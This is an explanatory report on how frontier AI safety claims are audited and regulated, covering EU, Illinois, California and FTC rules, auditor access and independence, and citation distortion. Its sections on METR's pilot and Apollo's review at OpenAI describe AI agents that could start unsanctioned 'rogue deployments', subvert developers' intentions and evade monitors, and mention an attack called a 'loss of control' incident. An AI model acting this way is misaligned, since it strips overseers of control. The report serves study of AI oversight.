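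The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not approve the model before release in either case. After release, it can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and, for a serious risk, have the Commission order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The public may see only a summary, which the code requires only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

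The code also calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate each model, with two exceptions. The first covers models that the signatory can show are at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. This avoids repeating work for small updates, but it relies on the same assumption Google made when it reused old stealth results for a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second exception is for a signatory that has searched early but found no qualified evaluator. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. The signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It can then release the model without outside evaluation, so the strength of this requirement depends partly on how many qualified evaluators there are.

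### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030.

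The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

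The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. A developer could therefore pass by carefully following a weak framework. In the lift example, the auditor would confirm that the owner tests the brake every six months, as her policy requires, but would not ask whether testing it with an empty car is a fair test.

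The same section of the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of compliance with the whole section has to cover those statements. The law doesn't specify how closely the auditor must examine them. A thorough auditor would ask what evidence supports a phrase such as "very low risk", but another could simply note that nobody had shown any statement to be false.

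The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also get the redacted version, and DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles them to the full one. They may therefore have to judge an audit without some of the evidence the auditor saw.

From January 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. It contains no evidence about the safety of any model, so state officials have no safety argument to accept or refuse.

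### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that a state agency has designated because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary, and the text states that no developer has to hire such an organisation to release a model.

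The legal benefit of a good audit shrank as the bill went through the legislature. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version gave developers of certified models a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If such a model injured someone, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care, so a court can ask what the auditor examined. This matters if the audit covered only procedures.

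The second law restricts who may audit compliance with state AI law. The state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out these audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence, and the public can report misconduct. Registration is a weaker credential than designation under SB 813 because auditors don't have to demonstrate the same expertise. There may still be too few competent and independent auditors.

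### The federal position

No federal statute sets safety requirements for frontier models in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, if a company falsely told customers that it was following the accord, the government could treat that statement as deceptive.

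Two proposals would make outside checks part of federal law. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire independent verification organisations for audits, and the government would license and oversee those organisations. The proposed FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed verification organisations. Licensing would let the government remove a careless verifier, but developers would not need a regulator's permission to release a model unless Congress added that requirement. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal act could also replace some current state requirements.

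### Answering for a false statement

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. Illinois has adopted almost the same wording.

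Both states exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so good faith alone is not a defence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exemption among the changes that weakened SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the penalty clause names only large developers.

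The gap in the bioweapon filters, which Anthropic had listed among its main protections in its February 2026 Risk Report, shows how the test might work. A court would first have to decide whether the omission was material, given how many conversations the gap affected and who was having them. If it was material and Anthropic did not know about the gap, the case would depend on whether the company had good reason to believe the filters ran everywhere. A recent check of the filters' coverage would be a good reason, and a much better one than an untested assumption.

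An Attorney General would need inside information to bring such a case. California protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation. It also requires developers to keep for five years the unredacted version of anything they publish. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers can't stay entirely silent, because they have to publish summaries of their assessments, but they can be vague. "We consider the risk low" is much harder to prove false than "the model fails at least 95 per cent of these tests", so the ban may discourage the precise statements that outsiders could check.

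### The FTC's rule on evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, applies an older and in one respect stricter rule. Under its 1983 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that makes a claim without adequate support breaks the rule even if nobody proves the claim false.

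In April 2025 the FTC used this rule against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

According to the FTC, Workado said it had trained the underlying model on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the model had learned to classify only academic writing. This explains the difference, and the same problem is familiar from safety cases. Even a sound result on academic texts would not have supported a claim about marketing copy or news articles unless the developer could justify extending the result to them.

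Workado settled the case, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The company may not make claims about the tool's effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order imposed no fine, but a company that breaks such an order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

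The FTC has also acted on claims about physical safety. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv settled and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

### What a developer would need in order to say "proven safe"

The FTC judges a claim by what a reasonable customer would understand it to mean, whatever technical meaning the company intended. Someone who reads that a chatbot is "proven safe" will probably think strong evidence shows it won't cause serious harm in ordinary use. To support that claim, the developer would need evidence for every important way the product could cause harm under the conditions in which people use it, so a mathematical proof about one component would not be enough.

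"Proven" also raises the amount of evidence required. Under the 1983 statement, an advertiser that uses a phrase such as "tests prove" is expected to have "at least the advertised level of substantiation". Even advocates of formal proof do not expect to prove a general-purpose chatbot safe soon, so a developer would find it very hard to support a claim that its chatbot is "proven" safe. It could more easily defend a narrow statement, such as "we proved that this program meets its specification, assuming the hardware works correctly". "Verified" is also risky if customers would take it to mean that an outsider did the checking.

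The rule has two important limits. First, a company must have the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. AWS may well have tests that support its "up to 99%" figure for automated reasoning checks, but readers of its announcement couldn't assess them. Second, the rule concerns claims made to sell something. A slogan on a product page clearly qualifies, but a technical report on the risk of a global catastrophe is much less like an advertisement. The FTC would have to show that the report was deceptive in commerce, and the company could argue that it was contributing to a scientific and public debate.

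### False claims and weakly supported ones

A developer may sincerely believe a safety claim but have little evidence for it. The table shows how state bans and the FTC's rule treat that situation differently, assuming that the statement is material and, for the FTC, that the developer made it to sell a product.

| Situation | State bans (California and Illinois) | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the claim is false | Violation | Violation |
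| The claim is false, but the developer had good reason to believe it | Exempt | Can be a violation, because the FTC need not prove intent |
| The claim is false, and the developer believed it on poor evidence | Likely violation, because the belief was not reasonable | Violation |
| The claim is true, but the developer had poor evidence for it | Probably none, unless it misled people about the evidence | Violation |
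| The developer says openly that its evidence is poor | Probably none | Probably none, if customers would notice and understand the warning |

Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from automated research is close to the fourth situation. METR agreed with the rating but found the published evidence for it inadequate. A state would have difficulty calling the rating false. If a company used a rating like that to sell a product, the FTC would ask what evidence the company had when it made the claim, and experience gathered afterwards would normally not count.

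Anthropic's summary of the staff survey behind the rating counted a missing answer as a no. The summary is a statement about the evidence, so someone can check it against the replies. Whether it was materially misleading would depend on how much that one answer mattered to the argument. But a developer that accurately reports the results of a badly designed survey has not made a false statement about them.

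## Independent auditors: access, payment and the right to publish

The FTC and the courts usually examine a safety claim only after someone complains. An auditor could examine it earlier and see evidence that the developer keeps from the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for this and defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts require deep access to confidential information. The evaluation goes further than the Illinois audit because the auditor may find that a developer followed its own rules but that the rules were too weak. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a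 professional interest in more auditing.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve a few weeks of tests or years of inspection, and anyone who relies on a favourable report needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor takes on trust |
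|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of several versions of a model, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards or documents | Most of what the company says, including that staff do what the documents describe |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff interviews | Careless practice, selective reporting of good results, and whether the company ran its tests as described | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor |
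| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

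At the two lower levels, an auditor can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception. Even mistakes may be hard to find, as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters illustrates. An auditor at AAL-1 would have read that the company used filters and largely taken its word. At AAL-2, the auditor would have checked some systems directly. If 50 systems (an invented number) should have had the filters and one did not, an auditor who checked ten at random would have had a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

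Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For example, a company may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal tool with broader permissions and weaker safeguards.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at AAL-1 and counted METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

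### METR's pilot at four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, assessing whole companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

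Unlike Anthropic in METR's earlier reviews, the companies could not veto the report, but each decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the withheld information was not important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this, because companies also removed interesting supporting details that the report does not identify.

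A company could also withdraw, without METR announcing it, any time before approving its information for publication, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided obvious comparisons between companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but one commenter on the report drew the natural conclusion that METR needs the companies more than they need METR.

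### Who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, fees not to depend on the findings, and audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, payment must come from someone other than the audited company, such as an insurer, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

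A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company, should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, does not meet this standard. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture and will pay for the evaluator's work directly.

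Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. The developer would not pay these non-profits, but they would still need its permission to examine the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor may soften its findings to keep that access. Someone also has to fund the non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

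Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluation team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, is one of the four assessors OpenAI chose. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

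There are few outside auditors to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and that METR had between 21 and 50 staff. METR now has six people at Anthropic. The same arrangement at six developers would take 36 people, which might be more than METR's entire staff at the time of that estimate.

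### Access and publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They were worried about trade secrets, some of which outsiders may need to know to judge a model's risk. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

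Ten days later Anthropic gave METR much stronger rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio in the lowest. On 16 November OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. The table compares four of the arrangements.

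| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
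| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with approved models, documents and staff | Findings go to OpenAI and the public |

SecureBio has the weakest publication rights in the table, although it covers the area where Anthropic's filters failed. Anthropic says it will consider expanding those rights after the review.

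Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But a bank does not choose its inspectors, and their regulator can act on what they find. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises another objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. They can still find serious problems in the areas they reach, but their report would provide little information about the rest of the company.

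OpenAI's programme is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

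METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a good result would not show that other models or internal tools are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify if the assessor finds that the company released a model on weak evidence, since no quick repair can change that.

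A company can influence what readers take from a report even without a veto. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

### Employees who talk to auditors

An auditor with full access to documents still needs employees to explain what is missing from them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October made such conversations riskier. In a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The statement did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak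 and Mikita Balesni. The matter partly concerned work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

Balesni, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He denies sharing the company's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext. All three fired employees said they had been punished for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

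In a fuller reply carried by Financial Express, OpenAI said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not say whether it had told them what the breach was. Outsiders therefore can't judge which account is right.

In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it discourages such contact. But under its arrangement with Apollo, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so the company would presumably learn who the employee was. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information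 with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the company against rumours and mistakes, but its effect depends on what Apollo can check. Apollo could look for monitoring records if an employee said that nobody was monitoring a test, but there might be no record to check if the employee said that an executive had ignored a warning in a meeting.

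### Whether an adverse finding has consequences

A company can let an auditor see and publish everything and still release the model after an adverse finding. Reports of the contracts mention no duty to delay a release in that case, and the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors, is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. This would discourage secrecy, but only at a company that cares about the auditor's opinion.

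Publishing an auditor's findings may have some effect through customers, insurers or courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Published findings could serve as evidence in such a case, usually after the harm, whereas an authority that had to approve a release could use them beforehand.

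### Scholl's rating-agency argument

Some advocates want the government to license private verifiers and let developers choose among them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such verifiers would compete to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If an agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient one. Strict agencies lost business at once, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened the lenient agencies' survival.

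Scholl thinks the incentives could be worse in AI. People who buy a building want the fire inspector to be strict because they don't want it to burn down. Some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since much of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

Letting developers choose their auditors can make an unsafe model more likely to pass, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, independently of the others. If an authority assigned one at random, the model would pass 10 per cent of the time. A developer that could quietly try one after another until it got a pass would succeed 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

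The advocates answer that the government would set the safety outcomes and could withdraw the licence of a verifier that failed to ensure them. In a version by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, the verifier could also penalise the developer. Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government certification too. He mentions random assignment as a remedy, but says it would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods. This second objection seems weaker, because an authority could reward better methods by giving more work to the auditors whose findings hold up.

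Licensing can work only if someone discovers lenient audits before they lead to a disaster. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees financial auditors. It would examine the quality of audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body might have caught the Nimrod's independent adviser, who signed without reading the reports. But Brundage and colleagues concede that conflicts of interest have persisted in financial auditing since the US created its board.

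A government agency could also do the audits itself, since it has no clients to lose. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology. By their own figures, however, the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, at least twice as many people as METR had in total.

### What an independent auditor still cannot settle

Better funding and access would not solve the scientific problems. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a larger system and then to many agents working together.

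The METR and Redwood investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, also said the field lacked good ways to understand and oversee many agents acting together. More time and staff would have helped with the workload, but not necessarily with the lack of oversight methods.

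The four claims that Apollo will examine at OpenAI show which questions access can answer:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

With complete records, an auditor could find strong evidence for or against the first three claims, though a successful attempt might have left no trace. Even if all the tests came out well, the auditor would still need a reason to believe that the model would behave the same way elsewhere. The fourth claim is a prediction about attempts that may not have happened yet. An auditor can plant examples of suspicious reasoning and count how many the monitors catch, but a model might reason in a way that nobody thought to plant.

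The field also has no generally accepted, detailed criteria for these audits, and no consensus on how much a model can change before it needs a new audit, according to Brundage and colleagues. An honest auditor with full access could therefore confirm that a monitor caught 95 per cent of planted examples, but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that is enough to release the model.

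## How an unchecked safety claim comes to be treated as fact

Most people never read a developer's risk report or an auditor's review of it. They learn the result from a news article, a later paper or a chatbot. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at a hacking test, with a certain set of tools and no internet access. A blogger writes that the model can't hack. A respected newspaper repeats this, a policy paper cites the newspaper, and a chatbot summarises all three as if they were independent sources. The final claim is much stronger than anything the developer measured, even though nobody lied.

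Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from medicine.

### A letter about hospital patients

In 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter that reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients. Becker notes in a BMJ editorial that only about a third of them had been prescribed narcotics. Canadian researchers later examined 608 articles that cited the letter. According to The Washington Times (2017), over 70 per cent used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81 per cent) did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

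That omission matters because a few supervised doses in hospital are very different from taking pills at home for years for back pain. Some authors also made the claim stronger. One text quoted by CBS News said pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". The journal added an editor's note in 2017, 37 years after publishing the letter. The count shows how authors misused the letter, but not how many prescriptions resulted.

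### Greenberg's citation network

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how a claim spread as authors cited one another. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this claim and the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

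Four of the papers, all from one laboratory, reported experiments that supported the claim. Six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. Yet the four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to experimental data.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another through their references. Paths can multiply without any new experiment. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 paths. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 for the opposing view.

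The table lists the main distortions he found, each with an invented equivalent for AI.

| Distortion | What Greenberg found | A similar error about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | The six unfavourable papers received 6 per cent of the citations to data | Citing a developer's risk report but never the outside review |
| Amplification | 95 per cent of paths ran through four reviews by one research group, which contained no data on the claim | Citing five news articles that all rely on one press release |
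| Diversion | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found the proteins in only two of five patients, in a few fibres | Citing a reviewer's agreement with a risk rating as approval of the evidence |
| Transmutation | "May represent early changes" became a statement that the changes come first | Turning "we think the model cannot do this" into "the model cannot do this" |
| Dead-end citation | 9 of 37 citations on that point led to papers that did not mention it | Citing a system card for a test it doesn't describe |

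The distortions also appeared in grant applications. Greenberg obtained copies of nine that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained citation bias or invented facts. When he simulated a network in which authors cited both sides equally, five of the six neglected papers became authorities alongside the favourable ones.

He studied only one claim, and a second person checked his reading of just 17 per cent of the papers, although these included all the experimental ones. He did not test whether the claim was true. Other researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Their authors cited one another heavily, but an article that questioned the operation was cited only twice. *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that papers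 that found harm from the plastics chemical bisphenol A were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

### An invented disease

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg made up an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online to test whether chatbots would repeat a false medical claim. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot then described the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* adds that chatbots can repeat false information even when it is obviously wrong.

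A made-up disease name is useful because nobody had written about the disease before. If a chatbot's answer includes accurate details from the fake papers, those details must have come from the papers or copies of them. But chatbots sometimes make up answers about unfamiliar names, so a good control would be a second invented disease with no papers about it. A few answers show that chatbots can repeat such a claim, but not how often they do.

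The OECD page shows how a claim can gain authority. It is labelled "AI generated" and has a notice that its information does not represent the organisation's official views. A writer who cites it as "the OECD found" would drop both qualifiers and make a machine's summary sound like the finding of an intergovernmental body.

Professional language may make false claims harder for chatbots to reject. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who gave 20 language models 3.4 million prompts based on hospital notes, health myths from social media and scenarios approved by doctors. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from false ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language.

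References don't solve the problem if an AI model wrote them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that when researchers had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental health, it invented 35 of the 176 citations and made errors in 64 of the 141 real ones.

### How far this applies to AI safety claims

The habits behind these errors also exist outside medicine. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited sources that do not exist. Expert reviewers in AI can therefore miss fake citations that a quick search would expose. However, inventing a source is a different fault from dropping a qualifier, and the count doesn't show whether any of the papers concerned safety.

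The percentages from medicine do not apply to AI safety claims. Several laboratories can examine the same kind of muscle tissue, but often only the developer has the data behind an AI safety claim. There may be no contrary results for authors to ignore, which makes the claim easier to repeat unchallenged. AI models also change within months, so a chain of citations has less time to grow than it did in Greenberg's network, which covered 15 years. The greater danger may be that people apply an old result to a new model.

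Corrections may not help much in either field. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a false claim is well established, authors' preference for citing papers that support it makes it harder to correct.

### What "Verified" meant in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a test of AI programming built from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Some of the original tasks had vague bug reports or tests that rejected correct fixes, so models looked less capable than they were.

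OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's creators screened its tasks for faults. Ninety-three software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people judging each one. The team discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a severe fault, which removed 68.3 per cent, and chose 500 of the rest. "Verified" therefore meant that three programmers had found no severe fault in a task's description or tests, not that anyone had verified a model's score. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training.

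The benchmark's name, which appears beside scores in many model announcements, does not include that warning. The SWE-bench website says people reviewed each task "to ensure" it was clear, correctly tested and solvable. Princeton's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, says software engineers validated every task "to be non-problematic".

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) were more careful. They examined 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the whole set was faulty. They were confident in this range partly because of the earlier human screening. They also warned of a high risk that models had trained on the tasks.

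In February 2026 OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of 138 benchmark tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent) had serious faults. One task required the model to create a function with a particular name that the bug report never mentioned.

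Those 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the full 500, already well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Reporting that "59 per cent of SWE-bench Verified is faulty" would therefore claim more than three times what the audit established. OpenAI's summary is also stronger than its detailed findings. In the summary, OpenAI says that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but the detailed figure also includes tasks with faulty descriptions and miscellaneous problems.

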